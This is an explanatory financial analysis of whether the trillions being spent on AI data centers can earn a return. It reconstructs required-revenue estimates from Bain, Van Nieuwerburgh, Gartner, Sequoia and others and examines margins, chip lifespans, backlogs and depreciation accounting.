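Bain believes that much of the revenue must come from innovation rather than employee productivity, according to Business Standard's *Bain* (2026). Dina quotes Crawford as saying that the public debate is "fixated on employee productivity" when paying for the infrastructure requires trillions more. In the introduction to Bain & Company's *Technology Report 2026* (2026), Crawford argues that AI should take on "superhuman endeavors" as well as do existing work better.

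This argument explains why the industry needs new markets, but needing them isn't evidence that they will appear. Bain's profit study provides more direct support. In it, Bain attributes 75% of the $4.7 trillion to innovation and competitive shifts, and predicts that AI will affect profits more than three times as much as the internet did, in half the time. Some of those profits would only move from one company to another. That could still help AI suppliers, because companies may buy AI to avoid losing profits to rivals, even if their industry earns no more overall.

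Crawford also writes that companies' operating budgets are moving from staff to tokens, the small units of text that AI labs charge for. This is a more concrete source of money than an unknown product, because most companies spend far more on staff than on software. But a company that pays for AI by employing fewer people is paying out of productivity gains, which Bain does not expect to be enough. The $900 billion for simulations and robots also comes from productivity gains, since it depends on doing existing research and manufacturing more cheaply. Without that $900 billion, the new markets that Bain has sized come to at most about $600 billion, and some of that is advertising that search engines already sell.

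## Estimates that start from a required return

Bain's division does not show how much profit investors would make if the industry reached $6 trillion. Other estimates start from the profit and work back to the revenue, as in the example of the $100 server. They divide the yearly capital charge by the operating cash margin:

required revenue = capital charge ÷ operating cash margin

A data center's chips wear out long before its building does, so each needs its own capital charge. At a 10% required return, the charge on $100 of equipment that lasts six years is about $23 a year. The charge on $100 of building that lasts 20 years is just under $12 a year, because the owner has longer to repay the money. If two data centers cost the same, the one with more of its cost in chips needs more revenue each year.

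### Van Nieuwerburgh's model of the American buildout

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, has used a required return to estimate how much revenue new American data centers need. The March 2026 draft of his paper covered only their cost, and later versions of his model added the revenue estimate.

Van Nieuwerburgh starts with the 200-megawatt campus that costs $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, at $11 million per megawatt, and substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion. The other $5.6 billion pays for computing equipment. In his September draft, he assumes that about 167 of the 200 megawatts reach the computers, while cooling and other overheads use the rest. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can run roughly 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, which leaves about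 $0.9 billion for networking, storage and other equipment.

EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) gives his results for the United States as a whole. In the central case, companies invest nearly $9 trillion there from 2025 through 2032 and have 188 gigawatts of additional capacity operating by the end of that period. With a 50% operating cash margin and a six-year equipment life, that capacity needs $3.55 trillion of revenue a year to earn investors a 10% return.

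This "mature" requirement applies once all the buildings, power systems and computers are fully in use. Like Bain's figure, it is not a forecast of sales. It covers data centers in the United States, but their customers can be anywhere.

The investment total is higher than the $7.7 trillion that 188 gigawatts would cost at $41 billion each. Rising prices can explain the difference. The cost of a campus rises by about 4% a year, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview with Van Nieuwerburgh. If companies add the same capacity every year from 2025 to 2032, the average gigawatt costs 15% more than in 2025, and the total comes to $8.9 trillion.

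The September version of the model had $10.3 trillion of investment and a required revenue of $3.725 trillion. The investment figure included money spent by 2032 on another 118 gigawatts that would open after that year. The newer scenario leaves out later proposals and allows for cancellations and downsizing among the announced projects. This explains how investment could fall by more than $1 trillion while operating capacity rose from 183 to 188 gigawatts.

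### Reconstructing the $3.55 trillion

The published assumptions are enough to come close to Van Nieuwerburgh's result. The table is a reconstruction of his calculation. It rounds the investment to $9 trillion, puts two-thirds of it into equipment, and assumes that buildings and power systems last 20 years.

| Part of the investment | Cost | Useful life | Capital charge at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
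| Computing equipment | $6 trillion | 6 years | $1.38 trillion a year |
| Buildings and power | $3 trillion | 20 years (assumed) | $0.35 trillion a year |
| Total | $9 trillion | | $1.73 trillion a year |

Dividing $1.73 trillion by the 50% margin gives required revenue of about $3.5 trillion, within 3% of the published figure. Assuming a 15-year life for buildings and power would raise the result to $3.54 trillion, but rounding could also explain the gap. The same formula comes within 4% of the results EconoTimes reports for a lower margin and for a shorter equipment life, so the model very probably works this way.

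Equipment is two-thirds of the cost but 80% of the capital charge. When the first chips wear out after six years, owners have to replace them, and the charge starts again. Owners therefore need the $3.55 trillion every year for as long as the data centers operate, unless replacement chips become cheaper.

For a single campus, the formula gives a capital charge of $1.6 billion a year and a required revenue of $3.2 billion, or 39% of the construction cost. The campus holds about 84,000 chips, so each chip must earn about $4.30 every hour of the year. If customers use the chips only 70% of the time, the price must exceed $6 an hour.

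Current chip earnings are weak evidence that chips will earn as much in the 2030s. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the current shortage "can support attractive pricing" but does not show what prices will be once the projects now under construction open. His model assumes that owners will open 188 gigawatts of capacity, all of which will compete for customers.

The 50% margin leaves half of the campus's revenue, $1.6 billion a year, for running costs. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity to run all 200 megawatts around the clock would cost about $140 million a year, less than a tenth of that. Repairs and staff add to the bill, but a company that only rented out chips might keep more than half of its revenue. The 50% margin seems a better fit for a company that also pays for software, research and sales.

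The 10% is an *unlevered* return, meaning that the calculation ignores how much of the money is borrowed. Borrowing can make a project look cheaper. For Meta's Hyperion data center, Van Nieuwerburgh reports, lenders provided $27 billion of about $30 billion at 6.58% interest. If the owners wanted 15% on the remaining tenth, the average cost of the money would be only 7.4%. But the lenders were relying on Meta, which is the only tenant and has to cover the shortfall if it leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum. Meta therefore bears a risk that does not appear in the interest rate. An unlevered return of 10% includes a charge for that risk no matter who bears it.

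The amount of construction is the more doubtful part of the model. Extending Bain's spending path to the same eight years gives about $8.8 trillion for the whole world, roughly what Van Nieuwerburgh expects in the United States alone. He starts from announced projects, and many of those he still counts after his adjustments may never open. In his March draft, he warns that shortages of chips and other hardware could prevent tens of gigawatts from being built. Each unbuilt gigawatt would reduce the required revenue by about $19 billion a year.

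### Gartner's total through 2030

On October 14, 2026, Gartner published a similar estimate, but for cumulative rather than annual revenue. It calculated that owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on invested capital (Gartner, 2026). According to *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026), Gartner expects business and consumer AI to bring them no more than $3.6 trillion over that period, which would leave a gap of at least $4.9 trillion.

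The $8.5 trillion is a total over several years, so it can't be compared directly with Bain's $6 trillion a year or Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion a year. Spread evenly over 2025 to 2030, it is $1.4 trillion a year, but that average understates the later years because owners will have far more capacity to pay for in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner's spending forecasts make it possible to estimate the yearly amounts. Dhruvaraj reports nearly $1 trillion of spending in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) gives a total of $7.5 trillion for 2025 through 2030, which leaves about $0.5 trillion for 2025. Growth of 17% a year after 2026 fits these numbers and takes spending to almost $1.9 trillion in 2030.

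The next table applies a 12% return to that spending and takes all other inputs from the reconstruction of Van Nieuwerburgh's model. It assumes that new capacity starts earning revenue halfway through the year the owner pays for it.

| Year | Capex | Average investment in use, at cost | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.50 trillion | $0.25 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2026 | $1.00 trillion | $1.00 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
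| 2027 | $1.17 trillion | $2.09 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.37 trillion | $3.36 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.60 trillion | $4.84 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.87 trillion | $6.58 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Total | $7.5 trillion | | $7.5 trillion |

The $2.7 trillion for 2030 is the figure to compare with other yearly estimates. It would rise to $3.1 trillion in 2031, when everything bought by the end of 2030 would be in use for a full year.

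The reconstructed total is $1 trillion below Gartner's. Gartner may assume shorter asset lives or a lower margin, or it may count part of the cost of borrowing twice. A return on invested capital is normally calculated on all the money in a project, including loans, so a 12% return should already cover the interest. Adding interest separately would raise the required revenue above the amount that yields a 12% return.

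Gartner's $3.6 trillion also excludes revenue after the 2030 cutoff, though a chip bought that year will do most of its work later. The $4.9 trillion is therefore the shortfall at the cutoff, and owners could still make up some of it afterward. Gartner does not expect the 12% return before the end of 2032. That is a much weaker claim than saying the money is lost, although the firm does warn of large write-downs.

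In *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, Cooter (2026) presents Gartner's estimate alongside Bain's and concludes that a lot of the investment is "never going to make a return". Neither estimate establishes that, because Gartner's stops in 2030 and Bain's calculation doesn't include a return.

### How much of the money reaches the owners

Bain's $6 trillion appears to be what final customers spend, whereas Gartner counts only what data center owners receive, which is much less. Hong reports that Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and that no more than 30% of such revenue will count against the investment in data centers. Most of the rest goes to companies that sell models and applications.

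The $4.4 trillion is almost certainly a yearly figure. If it were cumulative, 30% of it would be $1.3 trillion, far below the $3.6 trillion that Gartner attributes to data centers. As a yearly figure, it would give owners at most $1.3 trillion in 2030, about half of the $2.7 trillion in the reconstruction.

Gartner is thus much more optimistic than Bain about customer spending. Its $4.4 trillion figure is more than twice Bain's highest estimate of what existing AI products could earn in 2031, though Gartner probably includes more kinds of software and services. Gartner still finds a large gap because it expects so little of the money to reach the companies that paid for the chips. If their share is 30%, customers would have to spend at least $28 trillion through 2030 for these companies to collect their $8.5 trillion.

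### Earlier estimates by Sequoia and JPMorgan

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, made an early estimate of this kind in *AI's $200B Question* in 2023. He started with $50 billion of yearly sales of Nvidia's chips and doubled it, because each dollar spent on a chip meant about another dollar for the energy to run it. He doubled the result again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. The resulting $200 billion was the revenue that one year's chips would have to bring in over their lifetime.

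By June 2024, the same multiplication gave $600 billion, according to Cahn's *AI's $600B Question* for Sequoia Capital. That figure implies yearly Nvidia sales of about $150 billion. Cahn now included buildings and backup generators, as well as energy, in the second half of the cost.

His $600 billion is a yearly requirement only if companies buy the same number of chips every year. Each year's revenue from all the chips in use then equals the lifetime revenue from one year's purchase. While purchases are growing, the industry needs less than $600 billion a year. The method also treats a dollar earned in a chip's last year as equal to one earned in its first, so it includes a profit margin but no yearly rate of return.

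Cahn's method is closer to Bain's than to Van Nieuwerburgh's. In it, chips are 25% of required revenue, and all data center costs, including energy, are 50%. Capex includes buildings but not energy, so it must be between 25% and 50%. By this method, Bain's $1.5 trillion of capex would require between $3 trillion and $6 trillion of revenue, and Bain's own figure is at the top of that range.

JPMorgan estimated in 2025 that a 10% return would require about $650 billion of revenue a year. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), a note from the bank's asset management arm, repeats the figure and compares it to $35 a month from every iPhone user.

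Aliaga's estimate of $650 billion in annual revenue is surprisingly low if it covers the whole buildout, which Aliaga says could exceed $5 trillion. A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year before investors get any of their money back, which would leave $150 billion for electricity, staff and replacement chips. On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, the same investment would need about $1.9 trillion in annual revenue. But Aliaga describes the $650 billion as the revenue needed for a return on "current AI investments", which may mean a smaller sum. On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, $650 billion would support about $1.7 trillion of investment, or roughly three years of hyperscaler capex at the $533 billion then planned for 2026.

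Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 JPMorgan had raised its forecast of worldwide AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would now be about $700 billion, still far below the other estimates.

### What the method gives for Bain's spending

The capital charge method also works on Bain's own forecast. If capex grows steadily from $780 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031, it totals about $6.7 trillion over the six years, and all of the equipment is still within its useful life in 2031. With Van Nieuwerburgh's return, margin and equipment life, and the same 20 years for buildings, the capital charge is about $1.3 trillion. The required revenue is then $2.6 trillion, less than half of Bain's $6 trillion. (Including the hyperscalers' capex from 2025 would add less than $0.2 trillion.)

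Bain's ratio would fit better if the industry had already been spending $1.5 trillion a year for a long time. After 20 years at that level, owners would have $6 trillion of working equipment and $10 trillion of buildings and power systems, valued at cost. The required revenue would be about $5.1 trillion, and capex would be 29% of it, close to Bain's 25%. In 2031 the industry will be far from that point, because most of its buildings will be new and much of its equipment will date from years of lower spending.

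Bain's $6 trillion could still be right for 2031 if only about 21% of customers' spending is left to pay for capital. In the earlier example of the $20 subscription, the hyperscaler received 60% of what the customer paid. If it kept half of that after running costs, 30% would be left for capital, and customers would have to spend $4.3 trillion a year. If owners received only 30%, the most that Gartner expects, and again kept half, 15% would be left for capital, and customers would have to spend $8.5 trillion a year. (The match with Gartner's cumulative total is a coincidence.) Bain's $6 trillion corresponds to owners receiving about 43% of what customers pay and keeping half of that.

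## The case that the investment can pay for itself

The companies that build data centers defend the spending mainly by pointing to customers they can't yet serve. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

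That increase is worth about $43 billion a year. On Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, a new campus needs annual revenue equal to 39% of its construction cost, so $43 billion would support about $110 billion of new data centers. Microsoft expects its capex to reach about $170 billion in 2026, some of it for sites that have not opened. Its cloud revenue is growing at roughly the pace the investment requires. But some of Azure's growth comes from ordinary cloud services, and some comes from AI labs that are spending their investors' money.

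### How long the shortage can last

Other evidence of a shortage comes mostly from people who profit from one. The infrastructure investor Stonepeak writes in *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* that Microsoft has disclosed $80 billion of Azure orders it can't fill for lack of power. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nebius Has 40% Upside in 2026* (2026), an article recommending a neocloud's shares, cites data from the property firm CBRE that show rising prices and almost no vacant data center space.

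Chip rents allow a more direct test. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, used a neocloud rate of $3.33 per chip-hour in its May 2026 stock market prospectus. At that rate, the 84,000 chips on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would bring in about $2.5 billion a year if they were rented around the clock. The campus has an annual capital charge of $1.6 billion, so the owner would earn a 10% return by keeping 65% of revenue after running costs. That looks achievable for a company that only rents out chips. If the chips were rented 70% of the time, the owner would have to keep 93% of revenue, which does not look achievable. The newest chips probably rent for more than $3.33, but the investment still depends on keeping them rented.

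Van Nieuwerburgh's warning that shortage prices may not last applies to the market estimate in SpaceX's prospectus. The prospectus uses the $3.33 rate and a forecast of about 165 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030 to estimate a $2.4 trillion market for AI infrastructure. The estimate assumes that owners can add all that capacity without cutting their prices.

Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* argues that scarce power, labor and equipment limit how fast supply can grow, which makes prices unusually durable. Stonepeak's figures support this, showing that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due to open in one year were under construction. In Latitude Media's *Needing both power and revenue data center construction faces hesitation*, the energy executive Brian Janous predicts that demand for computing will exceed available power through 2030.

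Even if Janous is right, the shortage protects early buyers much more than late ones. A chip with a six-year life would be in use mostly during the shortage if bought in 2026, but almost entirely after it if bought in 2030. If capex grows steadily toward Bain's forecast for 2031, nearly half of the spending from 2026 through 2030 will come in the last two years.

Builders are also paying shortage prices for chips and memory. In *Follow the Money*, the investor Newton (2026) puts operating margins over the previous year at about 60% for Nvidia and 66% for the memory maker Micron, which made a large loss in its 2023 fiscal year. Newton expects margins to collapse if new chip and memory factories open in 2027 and 2028 as planned, or if hyperscalers slow their spending. Cheaper equipment would help anyone who builds after that, but it would also let newcomers undercut owners who bought at the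 peak. One investor quoted in EconoTimes' *AI investors differ on whether spending will pay off* (2026) warns that companies with long-term debts could struggle if the price of computing falls.

### Who has signed the orders

Signed contracts offer some protection against falling prices. A company's *backlog* is the revenue it expects from contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 73% in a year to $677 billion, according to its earnings release for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Newton puts Oracle's at $638 billion. Many large computing contracts are *take-or-pay*, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic, for example, must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033.

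The protection depends on the customers' ability to pay, and a few AI labs account for much of the total. Newton lists a $250 billion commitment from OpenAI to Microsoft, which the two companies announced in October 2025. Together with Anthropic's $44.9 billion, that is slightly more than the $286 billion increase in Microsoft's backlog over the year. Some of OpenAI's commitment will already have turned into revenue, and part of Anthropic's may not have been in the September figure, but that leaves little room for growth in other customers' commitments. At Oracle, OpenAI accounts for about half of the backlog. The rating agency S&P cited this dependence when it downgraded Oracle's credit.

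OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years starting in 2027, or $60 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI now collects from all its customers in a year. Lenders rely on the hyperscalers' credit, which therefore depends partly on the labs' future sales.

Some of the labs' money also comes from their suppliers, an arrangement critics call *circular financing*. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the provider's computers. The provider reports $10 billion of revenue, but no money has come in from outside the industry. Newton gives the example of Microsoft, which funded part of its roughly $13 billion stake in OpenAI with Azure credits that OpenAI then spent on Azure. Nvidia has similarly invested in neoclouds that use the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

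Newton thinks these deals are neither fraudulent nor unusual, as long as nobody misrepresents them as collateral to attract outside money. The circular part of the Microsoft deal is also small, at $13 billion, or about 5% of what OpenAI has promised to spend with Microsoft.

A larger problem is that the AI labs don't yet have most of the money they have promised to spend. By Newton's count in July, OpenAI had commitments of about $1.15 trillion and Anthropic $180 billion to $190 billion. The two had raised about $305 billion from investors since 2024, less than a quarter of the total, and had already spent some of it. The rest has to come from future customers or investors. A backlog therefore shows that AI labs expect enormous demand, but the labs' own customers have not committed to spending comparable amounts.

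### Gains in advertising and other existing businesses

Companies may earn a good part of the return from sales they don't label as AI. If Meta uses AI to choose which ad each person sees, and more people click, it earns more from advertising but doesn't report the increase as AI revenue. The investment firm Activant Capital (2026) argues that Google and Meta are earning enough additional revenue this way to justify their capital spending "almost immediately".

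A dollar of this advertising revenue also yields more profit than a dollar of chatbot subscriptions, because a better-chosen advertisement costs little more to show. To earn a 10% return on $145 billion of capex, the top of its range for 2026, Meta would need about $28 billion a year after running costs, on the earlier assumptions about equipment and buildings. If Meta keeps 90% of each additional advertising dollar, it would need about $31 billion of additional advertising revenue a year, whereas a business with a 50% margin would need $57 billion of sales. Each further year of spending at this level would add $31 billion to the annual requirement.

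Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this revenue AI has produced, because nobody knows what Meta would have sold without it. The autumn results were mixed. Herrera reports that Alphabet's advertising was weaker in the third quarter, while Microsoft's search and advertising revenue rose 12%. But Azure accounted for nearly three-quarters of Microsoft's revenue growth, so most of its gain came from the cloud business, where analysts already look for AI revenue.

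Advertising is also too small to fill much of Bain's gap. SpaceX's prospectus puts the digital advertising market at $600 billion a year. If AI increased that by a fifth, the additional $120 billion would be 2% of $6 trillion. With a 90% margin, it would support as much investment as $216 billion of ordinary AI sales, or just under 4% of the $6 trillion. Hidden returns can justify an individual company's spending, especially Meta's, but they don't change the conclusion for the whole industry.

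### Wages as the measure of the market

The required $6 trillion in annual revenue is about a tenth of what the world pays for work, since world output is roughly $120 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it. The figure looks impossible next to technology budgets because the world spends only slightly more than that on all information technology.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a version of this argument on the October earnings call. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that as AI agents take on more valuable work, he expects "business-funded demand, with spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver". Bain's David Crawford describes the same shift, with operating budgets moving from staff to tokens.

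Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes much further, expecting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" around 2028. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, the average for cognitive workers. That would add $52 trillion to annual output, nearly nine times the required revenue. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, predicted in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years. Economists such as Anton Korinek and Pascual Restrepo have begun to model what happens to wages as human work becomes less necessary.

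How much work AI has to do to earn $6 trillion depends on what suppliers can charge. If they charge half of the wages they replace, AI has to do $12 trillion of work, a fifth of the world's total by value. If they charge a quarter, it has to do $24 trillion, or two-fifths. Many jobs are also partly physical, which limits how much faster thinking can speed them up. Builders still need months to put up a house even if an AI system can draw up the plans in minutes.

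Competition could push the price well below a quarter. At $3.33 an hour, a chip rents for about $29,000 a year, a sixth of $175,000. If one chip could do the work of one of Amodei's additional workers, competing suppliers would push the price of that work down toward the rent plus the cost of software. Customers would then keep most of the $52 trillion, and the owners of 300 million chips would receive less than $9 trillion a year.

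That is still more than $6 trillion, and it shows why low prices alone don't ruin the investment. Over the long run, a competitive market can settle at a price that covers running costs and the capital charge, because nobody would build new capacity for less. Owners lose money when they have built more than customers want at that price. Van Nieuwerburgh expects cheaper computing to increase demand, and according to 许, he quoted a data center developer who described a 12-mile line of waiting uses. Revenue grows only if usage rises faster than prices fall. If the price halves, customers must buy more than twice as much.

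There is little sign of such large gains in economic statistics so far. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has not yet delivered the promised productivity (Rogelberg 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype*). The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. If customers gain as much as they pay, $6 trillion of revenue would mean a net gain of about 5% of world output, seven times Acemoglu's figure. AI has improved greatly since then, so his estimate is weak evidence about 2031. But the argument from wages depends on AI taking over a large share of paid work within five years, and the size of the world's payroll is no evidence that it will.

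### What the spending implies about investors' beliefs

Companies are already spending as if they expect very large gains. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, infer from that spending how large the expected gains must be. Economists call this *revealed preference*. For example, someone who pays $5 for a sandwich presumably thinks it is worth at least $5.

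Wachter and Wachter add up the capex of the five hyperscalers from 2024 through 2027, using company forecasts for 2026 and their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. The total is $2,452 billion. They assume that before the boom these companies spent just enough to replace worn-out equipment, which was $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies must have owned four times that amount, or $620 billion worth.

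In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until one more dollar of it earns only the required return plus depreciation. If AI technology becomes *G* times as productive, the company wants *G* times as much equipment. It buys the difference at once and then replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The total spending is therefore:

spending = 620 × (0.25 + (G − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × G)

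Setting this equal to $2,452 billion gives G = 2.69. The table shows how the spending divides up.

| Purpose of the spending, 2024–2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replacing a quarter of the original $620 billion of equipment | $155 billion |
| Expanding the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion | $1,047 billion |
| Replacing a quarter of the larger stock, three times | $1,250 billion |
| Total | $2,452 billion |

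For the spending to break even, managers must believe that the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive. The required return doesn't affect this figure, because it is the same before and after productivity rises and so cancels out.

Wachter and Wachter then consider whether more jumps of the same size will follow. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030, which gives three scenarios. The last column below, which is not in their paper, follows from their figures for AI's share of the economy and the roughly $23 trillion of other output in their model.

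| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterward | Implied AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion | $5.5 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion | $14.8 trillion |

The spending through 2027 therefore makes sense if AI output reaches about $2 trillion a year, a third of Bain's required revenue. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because output here includes the companies' older cloud business. Bain forecasts $1.5 trillion of spending in 2031, which is more than companies would spend in this model after one more AI advance as large as everything they have responded to so far. Without such an advance, yearly investment in the model would fall to less than half of its 2027 level.

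Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% probabilities to represent maximum uncertainty, so the paper gives no evidence that another jump is likely. The model also treats AI output and all other output as the same product, so a large increase in the supply of AI services never lowers their price. If competition does lower it, productivity has to rise by more than 2.7 times for the owners to break even.

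Wachter and Wachter say that managers' belief in a jump doesn't establish that one has happened. They write that the jump appears in the investment data "but not yet in productivity data", and that if it never arrives, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history. They also consider a race in which each company builds as though it will win most of the market, so that together they build too much. To test this, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The required jump ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so even a company that expected to have the market to itself would need to believe in a large gain.

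Investors may hold weaker beliefs than the managers do. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) note that shares in AI companies have risen more than 25% since they first argued, in October 2025, that AI is in a financial bubble. They suggest that investors either expect the profits or "think enough other investors believe" in them. Someone who plans to sell next year can make money on a rising share price even if the data centers never pay for themselves.

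Even investors who are sincere and correct in their beliefs about the technology may not earn their money back. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, points out that investors were right about the internet's potential 25 years ago but "many still lost lots of money", as Pringle (2026) reports in *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers then needed, and much of the benefit later went to businesses that used the cheap capacity.

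## How equipment life, margins and returns change the answer

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of required revenue, $3.55 trillion a year, depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts and how much revenue is left after running costs. EconoTimes reports that the estimate rises to $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts three years instead of six, and to $5.38 trillion if the operating cash margin is one-third instead of one-half. The table's other cases come from the reconstruction of his model, scaled so that the base case equals $3.55 trillion.

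| Change to the base case | Required revenue | Difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (six years, 50% margin, 10% return) | $3.55 trillion | | Published |
| Equipment lasts three years | $5.7 trillion | +61% | Published |
| Equipment lasts four years | $4.6 trillion | +30% | Calculated |
| Equipment lasts five years | $4.0 trillion | +12% | Calculated |
| Equipment lasts eight years | $3.0 trillion | −15% | Calculated |
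| Margin of one-third | $5.38 trillion | +52% | Published |
| Margin of 60% | $3.0 trillion | −17% | Calculated |
| Required return of 12% | $3.8 trillion | +8% | Calculated |
| Buildings and power last ten years | $3.8 trillion | +8% | Calculated |
| Three-year equipment and a margin of one-third | $8.6 trillion | +143% | Calculated |

(The $5.38 trillion fits a margin of 33%, so the calculations for "one-third" use 33%.)

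Halving the life of the equipment less than doubles the required revenue. Buildings and power systems, which make up a fifth of the capital charge, last as long as before. Owners also get their money back from the equipment sooner, so they need a return on it for less time, and the yearly charge on $100 of equipment rises from $23 to $40 instead of doubling.

A 12% return makes much less difference. It raises the charge on $100 of equipment only from $23.00 to $24.30, because most of the charge repays the cost of the chips. The charge on $100 of buildings rises from $11.70 to $13.40, and the charge on the full $9 trillion of investment rises from $1.73 trillion to $1.86 trillion a year. Even investors who wanted no return would need about $2.4 trillion of annual revenue to recover their money.

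The $5.7 trillion requirement for equipment that lasts three years would be permanent only if each new set of chips cost as much as the last. But owners usually replace chips early because newer ones provide more computing per dollar. They could then maintain the same capacity for less, although competition might force them to keep spending as much as before.

CoreWeave's margin is close to the 50% that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes. Cape Fear Advisors, in *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years*, calculates that in one quarter of 2026 the company kept about $1.0 billion, or 48% of its revenue, before interest, tax and depreciation. CoreWeave leases much of its data center space, so its running costs include rent that Van Nieuwerburgh's model treats as a capital cost. An owner of the same buildings would have kept more. But CoreWeave's depreciation and amortization came to $1.15 billion, so it made an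 operating loss.

A one-third margin fits better when revenue means what final customers pay, because only about 30% of the $20 subscription in the earlier example was left to cover capital costs.

### The useful lives in the accounts

Companies set the useful lives they use to calculate depreciation and can change them. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the current figures from annual reports. The range for Oracle comes from *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026), an article for the investment firm Research Affiliates.

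| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some equipment | From five years to six in 2024, then back to five for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its 2025 annual report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in its fiscal 2026 annual report |
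| Oracle | Five to six years | Longer than a few years ago |
| CoreWeave | Six years | From five years to six in 2023 |

On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some equipment because AI technology was developing faster, while Meta lengthened the accounting life of some of its equipment. Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation and cut its net income by $1.0 billion. Meta's change reduced depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income. Neither change affected how long the machines would actually earn money, so neither affected required revenue.

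From July 2026, Microsoft depreciates its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. This also reduces its reported capex. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life usually counts as a purchase. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so it may no longer count as a purchase.

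The trade publication CFO Dive reports that the change lowered Microsoft's expected 2026 capex from $190 billion to about $175 billion. At Bain's 25% ratio of capex to revenue, required revenue would fall by $60 billion, even though Microsoft would be using the same buildings. The return method avoids this problem if it starts from construction costs, as Van Nieuwerburgh's model does.

### The dispute over how long chips last

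Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in late 2025 that hyperscalers overestimate how long their chips will last. He estimated that this would lead the companies to understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

If equipment really lasts three years, the error would now be even larger. Suppose that two-thirds of the hyperscalers' capex goes to equipment, that spending follows Bain's path after 2025, and that depreciation starts the year after purchase. If equipment bought from 2025 through 2027 lasts three years but the accounts assume six, depreciation over Burry's period would be about $420 billion too low.

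Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doubts that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected sale price from their cost before it calculates depreciation. If a company chooses too long a life, it will eventually have to report the loss. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

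There is good evidence that the hardware itself lasts. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud business shut down its last Nvidia P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Microsoft retired a later Nvidia chip, the V100, after eight. (These periods start at the chip's launch, so a chip that a company bought two years later had a shorter working life.)

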